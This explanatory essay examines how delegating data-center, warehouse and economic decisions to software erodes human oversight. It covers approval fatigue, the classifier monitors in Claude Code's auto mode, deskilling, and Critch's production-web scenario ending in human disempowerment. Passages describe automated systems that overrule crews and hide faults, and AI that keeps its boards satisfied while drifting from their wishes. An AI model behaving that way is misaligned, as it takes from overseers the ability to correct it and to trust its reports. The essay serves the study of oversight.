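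Operators can reduce their dependence on the grid by generating electricity themselves. xAI, for example, installed gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis. A company with its own turbines depends on fewer people at the local utility, but it needs mechanics and a steady supply of gas. Donnellan and colleagues expect the causes of power failures to change as more operators use on-site power and depend on fuel deliveries.

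Companies can also use software to adjust computing to suit the grid, for example by postponing a training run or sending the work to another region when a heat wave strains the power supply. In 2025, Google agreed with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its AI workloads when electricity demand is high. Such reductions can let a utility avoid building a power plant that it would need for only a few days a year. But a utility that counted on them would depend on Google's software to avoid blackouts on those days.

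Grid operators already let conventional software act without human approval when speed matters. Automatic controls adjust power plants' output every few seconds to balance supply and demand, and relays disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second. If the grid's frequency falls too far, other relays cut off customers. Dispatch software calculates, typically every five minutes, how much each plant should produce, while control-room staff watch the results and can intervene. People generally still decide when to take lines out of service and how to restore power after a blackout.

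Grid operators mostly use AI for advice. They use learned models to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and in 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI to analyze reports of planned outages. Google used software in a similar way to cool its data centers in 2016, when staff acted on the software's recommendations. Grid operators have more reason than Google to move slowly, because a bad decision could black out a region rather than overheat one company's servers.

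### The people a data center still needs

A large site's design and stocks strongly affect how long it could run after losing one of its human inputs. The times below are rough estimates.

| Human input | What would happen without it | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel suppliers | On-site gas turbines would stop; diesel generators would run until their tanks were empty | Minutes for piped gas, a day or two for diesel |
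| Grid and power-plant staff | Automatic controls would keep power flowing until a fault or an empty fuel store needed attention | Hours to weeks |
| Technicians | Broken machines would accumulate, and a failed pump or switch could stop many at once | Weeks to years |
| Makers of spare parts | Technicians would use up their stock and then take parts from other machines | Months to years |
| Chip plants | Expansion would stop, and old chips would have no replacements | At once for growth, years for existing machines |

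Backup generators can't replace the grid for long at this scale. With cooling and other overhead, a site of New Carlisle's size could draw about 1,240 megawatts at full load. Running it on diesel for a day would take roughly 8 million liters, or about 240 tanker trucks. Cutting its grid power would therefore stop the site quickly, but could also leave nearby homes and hospitals without power.

Withdrawing technicians would work much more slowly. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, at eight per machine, has 12,500 machines. If each failure removed one machine for good, half would be gone in a little over three months. Software repairs would fix some failures, so the machines would last longer than that. If only one failure in ten needed a person, half the machines would still be running after two and a half to three years, provided that the cooling and power equipment kept working.

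People could stop a site by refusing to repair it, but this would not work in an emergency. It would not cut power to the neighborhood, though it would disrupt any hospital or shop whose software ran there. If Meta's cable robots succeed, they would weaken this form of control, but the site would depend just as much on fuel and the grid.

Chip plants have even less effect in the short run. Operators replace servers after about 41 months on average, often because newer ones perform better, so many servers could keep working longer. A halt in chip production would stop AI companies from adding computing power long before it shut down their existing data centers.

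## How decisions and skills pass from people to software

Google's cooling staff and Amazon's product buyers both started out working with software they could overrule, and ended up leaving nearly all the decisions to it.

The usual sequence inside one operation has five stages:

| Stage | What people do | Why the company moves on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software advises | Make each decision and carry it out | Carrying out good advice by hand is slow |
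| A person approves | Accept or reject each action in advance | Nearly every answer is yes, and the machine has to wait for it |
| A person handles exceptions | Step in when the software asks for help | Exceptions become rare, and idle staff cost money |
| A person reviews afterward | Check a sample of past decisions | The checks find little, and the decisions outnumber the hours available |
| Nobody reviews | Look at totals such as cost and output | |

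Companies often skip stages, and one building can be at several stages at once. Companies also sometimes return to an earlier stage, as Klarna did when it started recruiting customer-service staff again.

Programmers have gone through these stages quickly, and there is better data on them than on warehouses. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for most subscribers, so a classifier (a program trained to tell dangerous commands from safe ones) does the checking. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who now runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He goes back to approving each action when the work affects other teams.

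### When approval becomes a formality

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's test with commands known to be dangerous is better evidence. People blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent, while an automated classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent, according to the software vendor Hyrax. The share that people blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent once they had answered 50 or more requests.

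Users rejected Claude Code's proposals much more often when it showed them a plan for a whole task, turning down 39 percent of these plans. People evidently still check when a question is big enough to be worth thinking about and doesn't come up constantly.

A good track record also makes people check less. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described examining a system's work until it seemed to be doing a good job and then leaving it alone. The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions failed visibly, and participants readily spotted these. Others had a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants often missed these defects and were confident anyway, in many cases because they had run general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

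It's uncertain how well this applies to physical work, where a person can sometimes see that a robot has dropped something. But if a manager's software, like Amazon's, recommends every three minutes that she move workers, she would get 160 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and reach the fiftieth after two and a half hours.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when a US government body consulted them. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. That is a sensible response to fatigue, but it also moves people from approving actions to handling exceptions.

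### Staffing for exceptions

A company that has people only for exceptions can work out how many it needs:

*operators needed = machines × exceptions per hour × hours per exception*

Take 1,000 robots and an operator who needs six minutes, or 0.1 hours, to clear an exception. If each robot has one every 10 hours, the company needs 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 operators on duty. If engineers improve the robots until each has one every 100 hours, it needs 1. (A real company would want some slack, because exceptions don't arrive evenly.)

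If the same fault stops all 1,000 robots and someone has to clear each of them by hand, the work takes 100 operator-hours. The crew of ten would finish in 10 hours. Because better reliability has cut the crew to one operator, recovery would now take 100 hours, which is more than four days without sleep.

The general rule is surprisingly simple:

*recovery time = (machines × hours per exception) ÷ operators = 1 ÷ exceptions per hour*

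If a company has just enough staff for ordinary exceptions, restarting the whole fleet takes as long as one robot normally runs between exceptions, regardless of the number of robots or the operator's speed. If robots ran for 1,000 hours between exceptions, one operator could look after ten of these warehouses, but a fault that stopped all ten would take about six weeks of continuous work to clear.

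The company would still be right to prefer the better robots. Going from one exception every 10 hours to one every 100 means each robot is stopped for about 79 fewer hours a year, ignoring time spent waiting for help. A fleet-wide fault once a year would stop each robot for about 45 hours more than before, since on average a robot waits half the recovery time. The company therefore gets more working hours from its robots even in a year with a complete shutdown. Its customers may be worse off, because they would hardly notice six-minute stoppages but could run out of stock in four days.

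Many common faults wouldn't need this much labor. If a supplier can withdraw a bad update and restart the fleet remotely, one person might fix everything within a few hours. The number of workers matters when someone has to attend to each machine in person, for example because the robots' arms froze while holding goods. A company can also borrow workers from nearby companies, unless the same fault has stopped their robots too.

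### Bainbridge's ironies

The lone operator might not manage six minutes per robot in an emergency, either. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can leave people badly prepared for the work they still have to do. She was mainly concerned with industrial processes, such as those in chemical plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

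Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, often the hardest ones, that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Meanwhile the operators lose skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but one who has only watched for years may overcorrect and set it swinging, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the correction. Operators also take over only when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

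Operators also need up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching the automation is also hard. Experiments on attention have found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without thinking about what they mean. And if the company installed a computer because it can make decisions faster and consider more factors than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

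Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators rarely get practice. The staffing formula gives a company a reason to spend less, since fewer exceptions mean fewer people to train.

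Some workers resisted. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there to stop them.

### Automation that hides faults and resists correction

Bainbridge also warned that automatic controls can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. In a data center, for example, software might make up for a weakening pump by running the others harder. Temperatures would stay normal, and the staff would learn that the pump was failing only when the others had reached full capacity.

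In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), David Woods of Ohio State University presents findings from a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. Automated systems sometimes counteracted or overruled crews who were trying to fix a worsening situation. Some masked the misbehavior of other systems, or compensated for it until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Crews couldn't always tell which system had authority over what, and control could return to them late and abruptly.

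In 2009, the automatic flight system on Air France flight 447 detected faulty airspeed readings and soon returned control to the crew. They stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. The accident report, quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes.

A study of incidents can't measure how often automation prevents them. But in the 18 cases, crews played a central part in resolving the trouble, mostly by switching off parts of the automation or changing how they worked together. People can do that only if they understand the automation and have controls to override it.

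### How much skill people lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots still steered quite well, though only two said they at least sometimes practiced with all the flying aids off. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after aborting the landing.

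The researchers also fed the pilots false instrument readings and disabled the warnings that would normally identify the fault. All 16 noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but 12 followed it far enough to stray more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that paying attention to the automation helps preserve skill. The sample is small, though, and nobody had tested the same pilots before they flew automated aircraft.

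Steering skills may fade more than this experiment could detect, since it counted only fairly large deviations. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did, so a long career is a poor guarantee that a pilot could take over at short notice.

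The medical evidence is more mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies. The study covered 1,443 examinations done without AI, before and after the doctors' clinics adopted an AI detection tool. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. But the study had no control group, and other things changed between the two periods. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, according to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), so a heavier workload may explain the drop.

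A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9 percent of examinations before they used AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterward. The experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 percent. Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before.

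Timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when they did the unassisted ones, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Norwegian doctors' skill may have dipped and then recovered with practice. Such a recovery would help a plant that can keep running while its workers practice, but it would be less helpful to one that needs them at full skill as soon as they take over.

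AI can also improve the work enough to justify some loss of human skill. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' image-reading work by 44 percent.

Pilots and doctors still do their jobs regularly, even if machines help. Workers in a plant that has not run by hand for ten years have had no such practice, so they may have lost more skill than pilots or doctors have.

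### Why a company stops checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give an economic explanation for the last stages of delegation. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result:

*cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience*

A company automates a task if a machine does it for less than a worker's wage. It checks the machine's work only if checking costs less than the company is willing to spend on safety. When automating is cheap and checking is expensive, the company has a reason to use the machine unchecked. Much of the harm from a rare failure falls on others.

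In physical work, the time it takes to discover a mistake varies widely. A robot's grip is easy to check because a dropped box is obvious within a second. A decision to hold less stock or postpone maintenance may look fine for years, until a disruption shows that it was a mistake. Checking is therefore hardest in planning, where companies such as Amazon and Alibaba have already turned most decisions over to software.

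Catalini and colleagues also argue that automating junior work removes the people who would later do the checking. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. In its simplest form:

*yearly change in experience = hours of real work + hours of simulated practice − fading rate × experience*

Suppose junior staff do 1,000 hours of real work a year and the team's experience fades by 10 percent a year. Experience settles at 10,000 hours, where gains and losses balance. If machines take over 80 percent of the work and nobody adds simulator practice, experience falls slowly, to about 6,900 hours after five years, 4,900 after ten and eventually 2,000. At the ten-year point, verifying a decision costs about twice as much as it did at the start, if wages haven't changed, and the company may drop checks that used to be worth the money.

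In this account, experts also speed up their own replacement, because each correction they make becomes training data for the machine. Toyota's workers similarly supply training data when they demonstrate a job to the company's learning robots.

Using AI to check AI costs far less than using people. But Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the system it checks may miss the same mistakes. The measured amount of checking would then rise while real mistakes still got through.

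Their model explains the direction of change better than its speed. The speed depends on how fast experience fades, which the colonoscopy studies leave very uncertain, and on how much people learn from new jobs such as supervising a fleet.

### What it costs to go back

Delegation by itself does not mean people have lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that people may still hold effective decision rights, have replacements available and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. In a warehouse or factory, whether a replacement is available depends partly on the physical structure of the facility.

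To bring back human pickers, the manager of the imaginary warehouse would have to empty thousands of bins, widen the aisles, put up shelves and count the stock, and she could ship nothing in the meantime. Her old manuals describe the warehouse as it was before automation, and the current ones may be on the vendor's servers or assume that the screens work. Bainbridge also warned that operators who had become skilled with computer displays could be in serious trouble if an emergency disabled the displays. The former pickers have found other jobs, and their replacements would need training from someone who remembers how to do the work.

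All this affects whether it makes sense for the manager to use the stop button. Suppose she suspects a software fault that would lose the warehouse 20 days of trade if ignored, and fixing it would mean switching the system off for 10 days. If people could handle 80 percent of the orders by hand, as Maersk's chairman said its staff did after the 2017 cyberattack, the warehouse would lose only two days of trade by stopping. Stopping would then be worthwhile if she thought the fault was more than 10 percent likely to be real. If no one could take over, the warehouse would lose all 10 days, and she would need to be more than 50 percent sure.

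So she has the same button and the same legal right to press it, but she needs much stronger evidence before she does, and she has fewer experienced people who could provide it. If the shutdown would last 20 days or more, she would lose at least as much by stopping as by leaving the fault alone, even if she were certain the fault was real.

People have more trouble taking control back from software when they can't simply stop the system it runs. Bainbridge separated processes that people can shut down cheaply from those they have to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A warehouse can stand still for a week, but a power grid has to keep running, so its operators need another way to control it before they switch off the software.

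### Limits and automatic monitors

On this view, people can keep control without approving every action, by setting firm limits on what the software may do and having other software monitor it. Anthropic's test suggests that people are bad at judging each action, and a machine that waits for a tired person's approval is slow without being much safer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends specifying what an agent may do without approval, which saves people's attention for decisions that need judgment. Programmers can already run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it cannot do certain kinds of damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability. Physical systems can have limits too. Google's cooling software works within them, and a speed limit on a warehouse robot works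 at any hour.

Automatic monitoring also does better than people on the available numbers. Anthropic's classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. A person reviewing those 116 and catching the usual 13.6 percent would have stopped only about 16 more. A second classifier that was just as good and made entirely unrelated mistakes would have missed only about 13 of them, but one that made the same mistakes as the first would have missed all 116. The case for automatic monitoring therefore depends heavily on building monitors that fail in different ways, and on people testing whether they do.

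Companies can test their human overseers too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes measuring the quality of oversight. One way would be to slip fake faults into an operator's queue and count how many she catches. Bainbridge worried that inventing failures to keep operators alert might make them stop trusting the system.

Good limits and monitors would address much of the worry about decisions, because people would still choose what the system may do and could correct it by changing the limits. But they would lose the ability to manage without the system, because people don't learn to run a cooling plant by setting temperature limits. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if managers dismissed that idea.

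Setting the software's operating limits also depends on people who know the plant. A company may widen those limits over time, as Google planned to do for its cooling software. After ten years of good results, an engineer who had never run the plant by hand would find it hard to tell when the limits had become too wide.

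## How separate business decisions add up to an economy that people do not steer

While only some companies have automated, people can turn to the others, which still employ workers who know the work. An engineer who can't tell whether her plant's operating limits are too wide can ask someone at another company, and customers of a warehouse that breaks down can order from a competitor that still has workers to pick orders. If most companies automate for the same reasons, everyone loses these options at about the same time, although no company chose to remove them.

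*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, describes how separate business decisions could add up to an economy that people do not steer. Critch describes a *production web*, a group of automated companies that trade mainly with one another and need little from people.

### The production web

In Critch's story, software firms start selling a program that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the program can direct their staff for them, and companies that keep human managers begin to fall behind. The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, so they deal more and more with one another. Suppose a cement plant's software requests forty trucks by noon. A freight company whose software confirms the order in a second will get the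 work before a human dispatcher elsewhere has read the message, even if nobody at the cement plant prefers dealing with machines.

Critch imagines such trade developing among companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. The trade also includes factories whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site and electricity. In this scenario, software and robots replace the workers at most of these companies within a few years, and the workers leave with generous payments.

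For a long time people benefit, because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. This also makes the companies hard to challenge. Under antitrust law's consumer welfare standard, challengers have to show that a company's conduct harms consumers, which is difficult when goods are cheap and plentiful. Regulators can't follow the companies' dealings, and the boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on those companies for their basic needs. In one version, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who rely on them. The warehouse manager has the same problem with her stop button on a much smaller scale. The story ends with human extinction, after the companies use up farmland, drinking water and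 other things that people need and machines don't.

Critch offers this as an illustration and gives no data for it. As of late 2026, some of the first steps have happened. Software places Alibaba's restocking orders and plans Amazon's stock, but people still own and manage the companies involved.

### Why replacing one company would not stop it

In one version of Critch's story, managers' jobs are automated first, and in another, engineers' jobs are. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies' transactions instead of losing that business to digital currencies. The web of automated companies forms in every version because faster companies keep taking business from slower ones.

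He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. "Robust" means it continues after a disturbance, and "agent-agnostic" means it doesn't much matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. If the people in front swap places with those behind, the group still arrives. Similarly, if a court broke up the most automated freight company, its customers would move to the next most automated one.

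Critch regards competitive pressure as a control loop because it keeps pushing the economy toward faster production without anyone in charge. Correcting or closing a single company would therefore achieve little. Changing the plan for all the companies together might be easier, just as it can be easier to persuade a whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

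The pressure may be weaker than he assumes. A later reviewer who admired the post objected that, in nearly all its scenarios, a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. The American manufacturers that became less productive after adopting AI are another reason to expect delays. Delays would give people more time to respond, but the economy would still move toward automation if automated companies eventually did better.

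### Christiano's objection and Critch's reply

In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), asked where a company's AI would act against its owners. He accepted that competition would push companies to produce and reinvest a great deal. But he argued that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could also do this, automating all its work and trading with other automated companies, and still use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. The AI would work to secure food if they were running out, and would tell the board if the economy was heading for disaster. Christiano concluded that the scenario was dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned.

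Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might at first meet regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the software's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to carry on without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on it, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. Small departures from the boards' wishes then add up. Critch compares this to multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times, which gives practically zero. The comparison assumes that nobody corrects the departures along the way, but a thorough annual review might catch many of them.

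Christiano considers software a central example of misalignment if it keeps a board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants. The dispute is therefore partly about what "misalignment" means, but the definition affects how to classify the story. If the AI systems pursue their own goals at their owners' expense, the loss of control no longer has purely commercial causes. In Critch's version, each system works properly and follows its board's instruction to go faster.

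Two other assumptions divide them. One is how much an owner loses by continuing to spend money on people. Christiano thinks the loss is tiny. If all owners earn the same return on what they save, then

*new share of wealth = old share × G^(s/S − 1)*

where *G* is how many times larger the economy becomes, *s* is the owner's savings rate and *S* is the average rate. Christiano's example is an owner who saves 95 percent of her income while the average is 99 percent. He estimated that her share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, and this formula gives an even smaller loss of about 31 percent. An owner who saved only half her income would do much worse, keeping about 1 percent of her original share.

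That calculation suits costs that owners pay out of their profits. Critch's board worries instead that a company that waits for its directors may lose the contract altogether. It is doubtful that the company would have to wait, because directors could set limits in advance and review the results each month without delaying deals. The cost of their oversight would then be closer to Christiano's estimate. But directors would have to know the business well enough to choose good limits, and automation tends to erode that knowledge.

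The other assumption is that people could not agree to stop. Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that a handful of governments are powerful enough to force a slowdown. He said they already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction, and that reasonably honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger. Critch answered that the change could be too gradual to bring the leaders together. In his example, two countries both want to protect human values, but one develops a business culture devoted only to output. That country gains a small advantage, and the other copies its methods to keep up. Christiano asked why companies devoted to output would gain an advantage at all. He argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its discoveries with Chinese rivals, just to raise total production, would lose money and business.

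Christiano's view therefore depends on AI systems reliably telling their owners the truth and following their wishes. Critch's view depends on protecting people costing enough to determine which competitors win, and on agreements being hard to reach. Neither had data on these points in 2021.

### Why economies have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument, which would apply even if automated companies never formed a closed group. They start from the premise that economies and governments broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and with no guarantee that this will continue. In the United States, people do most of the buying and producing. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labor.

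The second premise is that two kinds of influence keep things this way. People exert one kind on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. They have the other kind because companies need workers, whose wages make them customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

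If companies and governments stop needing human labor, people will have less influence as workers and as customers. Dockworkers, for example, have bargaining power because a strike can close a port. If the port could run without them, a strike would no longer close it. They would also lose their wages from the port, and with less money to spend, they would have less influence as customers.

Fourth, AI systems may be better than people at following incentives that already cause harm. For example, a port operator that can pass the cost of delays on to shipping lines might use better software to find more ways to do so.

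The fifth premise is that other institutions won't make up for the loss. Companies can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A government could replace lost wages with payments funded by taxes on AI, but Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would depend more on the government for their income and safety, while the government would depend less on them and have less reason to listen to them. The conclusion is that if the economy and the state drift away from people's interests together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

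The argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. The main evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live fairly well but have little say in government. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has stayed one. For the argument to apply to today's democracies, governments that already answer to their people would have to stop doing so once they no longer needed them. Oil money may not have that effect, even if it keeps other governments from becoming answerable.

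Another objection is that Kulveit and colleagues overstate how well institutions serve people now. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 forum post, argues that their whole framework depends on institutions serving people well enough that people can correct mistakes, so overestimating this would affect the rest of the framework. The post also describes work by Subramanyam Sahoo (2026), who extends the argument by proposing that institutions delegate more to AI because people are slow, which causes people's abilities to decline and makes resistance steadily harder. If institutions serve people badly even while depending on them, being needed protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and people also have less to lose.

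### Land, energy and freight

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by ordinary measures. Kulveit and colleagues name land, energy, raw materials and supply chains as things people could lose.

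| Resource | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land | People keep their homes and farms, while automated companies decide how most other land is used | Factories and data centers outbid farmers, and many people can't afford food |
| Energy | Households can pay their bills but have little influence over where power plants go or who loses power in a shortage | Households can't afford heating, or utilities stop maintaining lines that serve only homes |
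| Freight | Parcels arrive, on routes and schedules that suit trade between companies | Trucks and ports carry machine parts because they pay more, and deliveries of food and medicine become unreliable |

The owner who saved half her income ends up with 1 percent of her original share in an economy 10,000 times larger, so she is about 100 times richer than before. She can buy far more of anything that factories can produce in greater numbers. But the supply of land can't grow that much, and if land prices rose in step with total wealth, she could buy only about 1 percent as much land as before. She could keep her home if she already owned it and could pay the taxes on it, but a tenant could be priced out.

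Energy and freight are less limited than land, since machines can build more power plants and trucks. Shortages would be more likely while demand grew faster than construction, or if companies stopped serving places with few profitable customers. Kulveit and colleagues add that some things could stay cheap, so people might have endless entertainment but be unable to afford what a farm produces.

Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment *permanent* only when people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. This could happen without a catastrophe, and while people remain numerous and prosperous.

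### Owners, voters and consumers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, AI researcher Tom Davidson defends a version of the common assumption that whoever owns the machines controls them. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own companies, land and shares, and that AI systems could invest the income for them. If AI systems earned wages, copies might multiply until their pay barely covered the cost of the computers they ran on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax those earnings at over 50 percent and give the money to people.

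Kulveit answered that owners depend on a government to enforce their property rights, so all these protections would rely more heavily on the state. Another reply pointed out that people who live on their investments, unlike workers, can't earn back savings they lose. Owners might also hold the wrong assets. The paper cites Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson answered that AI advisers could move people's money into the new industries. In 2025, however, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

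Kulveit also doubts that formal power lasts once real decisions move elsewhere. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another participant objected that kings lost their power through wars, revolutions and the threat of more. The comparison shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing power, but it is poor evidence that people lose power without noticing.

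The vote is a similar protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations that AI systems run and people own, and answers the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that the profits from automation have to go to someone, and that a human owner would be unlikely to want an AI to spend the company's assets on its own projects. *Position* treats voters' influence as less secure, and urges governments to pass the token tax before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. But a government that relied on a token tax would get its income from AI instead of from workers, much as rentier states get theirs from oil. The tax would give people an income without protecting their influence over the government.

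Consumers might still steer the economy through what they buy. Companies already sell a great deal to one another, but a steel mill's orders ultimately depend on people buying cars. Kulveit and colleagues expect this influence to shrink as people's share of spending falls and AI systems choose more suppliers and investments. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme version in which robots become legal persons, pledge to donate their earnings to charity, and end up as the world's main producers and consumers. In that scenario, stock indices rise with industries in which robots serve robots, so they are a poor guide to how people are doing.

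Consumers can lose influence even if machines own nothing. In Christiano's example, the economy reinvests 99 percent of its income, so consumers' purchases directly guide only 1 percent of spending, and whoever makes the investments decides most of what companies build. If owners still make those decisions, control has passed from customers to investors, but people may have lost control entirely if owners have left the decisions to software they can't effectively check.

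The most familiar reason for optimism is that past automation raised living standards, and workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, while AI might eventually take over nearly all of them. In their simplified projection, inspired by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. If the projection is right, rising wages in the early stages can't settle the argument, because both sides would expect them. Machines are still far from replacing all physical work, and Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, for example, has 3,000 employees.

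### Power in the hands of a few people

Davidson thinks it more likely that a small number of people will gain power while everyone else loses it. Most people own little capital, so if all income went to owners of capital, a few people would receive most of it. *Embodied AI* (2025) gives the example of a wealthy businesswoman who buys a fleet of humanoid robots while others have to rent theirs. Her returns could be unusually large because human strength and energy limit essential work such as growing food and building shelter. She would also have less reason to respond to workers' needs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how such owners could use wealth to gain political power and use that power to gain more wealth, making other people's interests less and less relevant to major decisions.

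This outcome does not require a coup or secret plan. Davidson points out that a small elite could come to dominate by letting markets run their course. He finds it hard to see how that elite would lose control if its AI systems were aligned, because a few dozen people would lead the main governments and AI companies, truthful AI advisers would warn them, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that a future in which aligned AI still leaves all humans without power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

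Kulveit disagrees about those leaders' position, arguing that the person at the top of a large organization often serves it more than they control it. A president or chief executive who acts against the organization's interests may soon lose the job. Another reply suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and AI then takes over. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the rest, because those who refused would have less power in the meantime.

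The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that power would concentrate even among people. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he notes that people were already cloning DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, very cheaply, and expects widespread ownership with many checks and balances. He also asks when humans were ever in control, and sees no good argument that AI systems would collude against them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could lose control without any collusion. Even if everyone had an obedient AI, people who let theirs act freely would outcompete those who insisted on making the decisions. Mowshowitz thinks human preferences have shaped events even with no one in charge, because systems that failed people badly enough eventually broke down or had to change.

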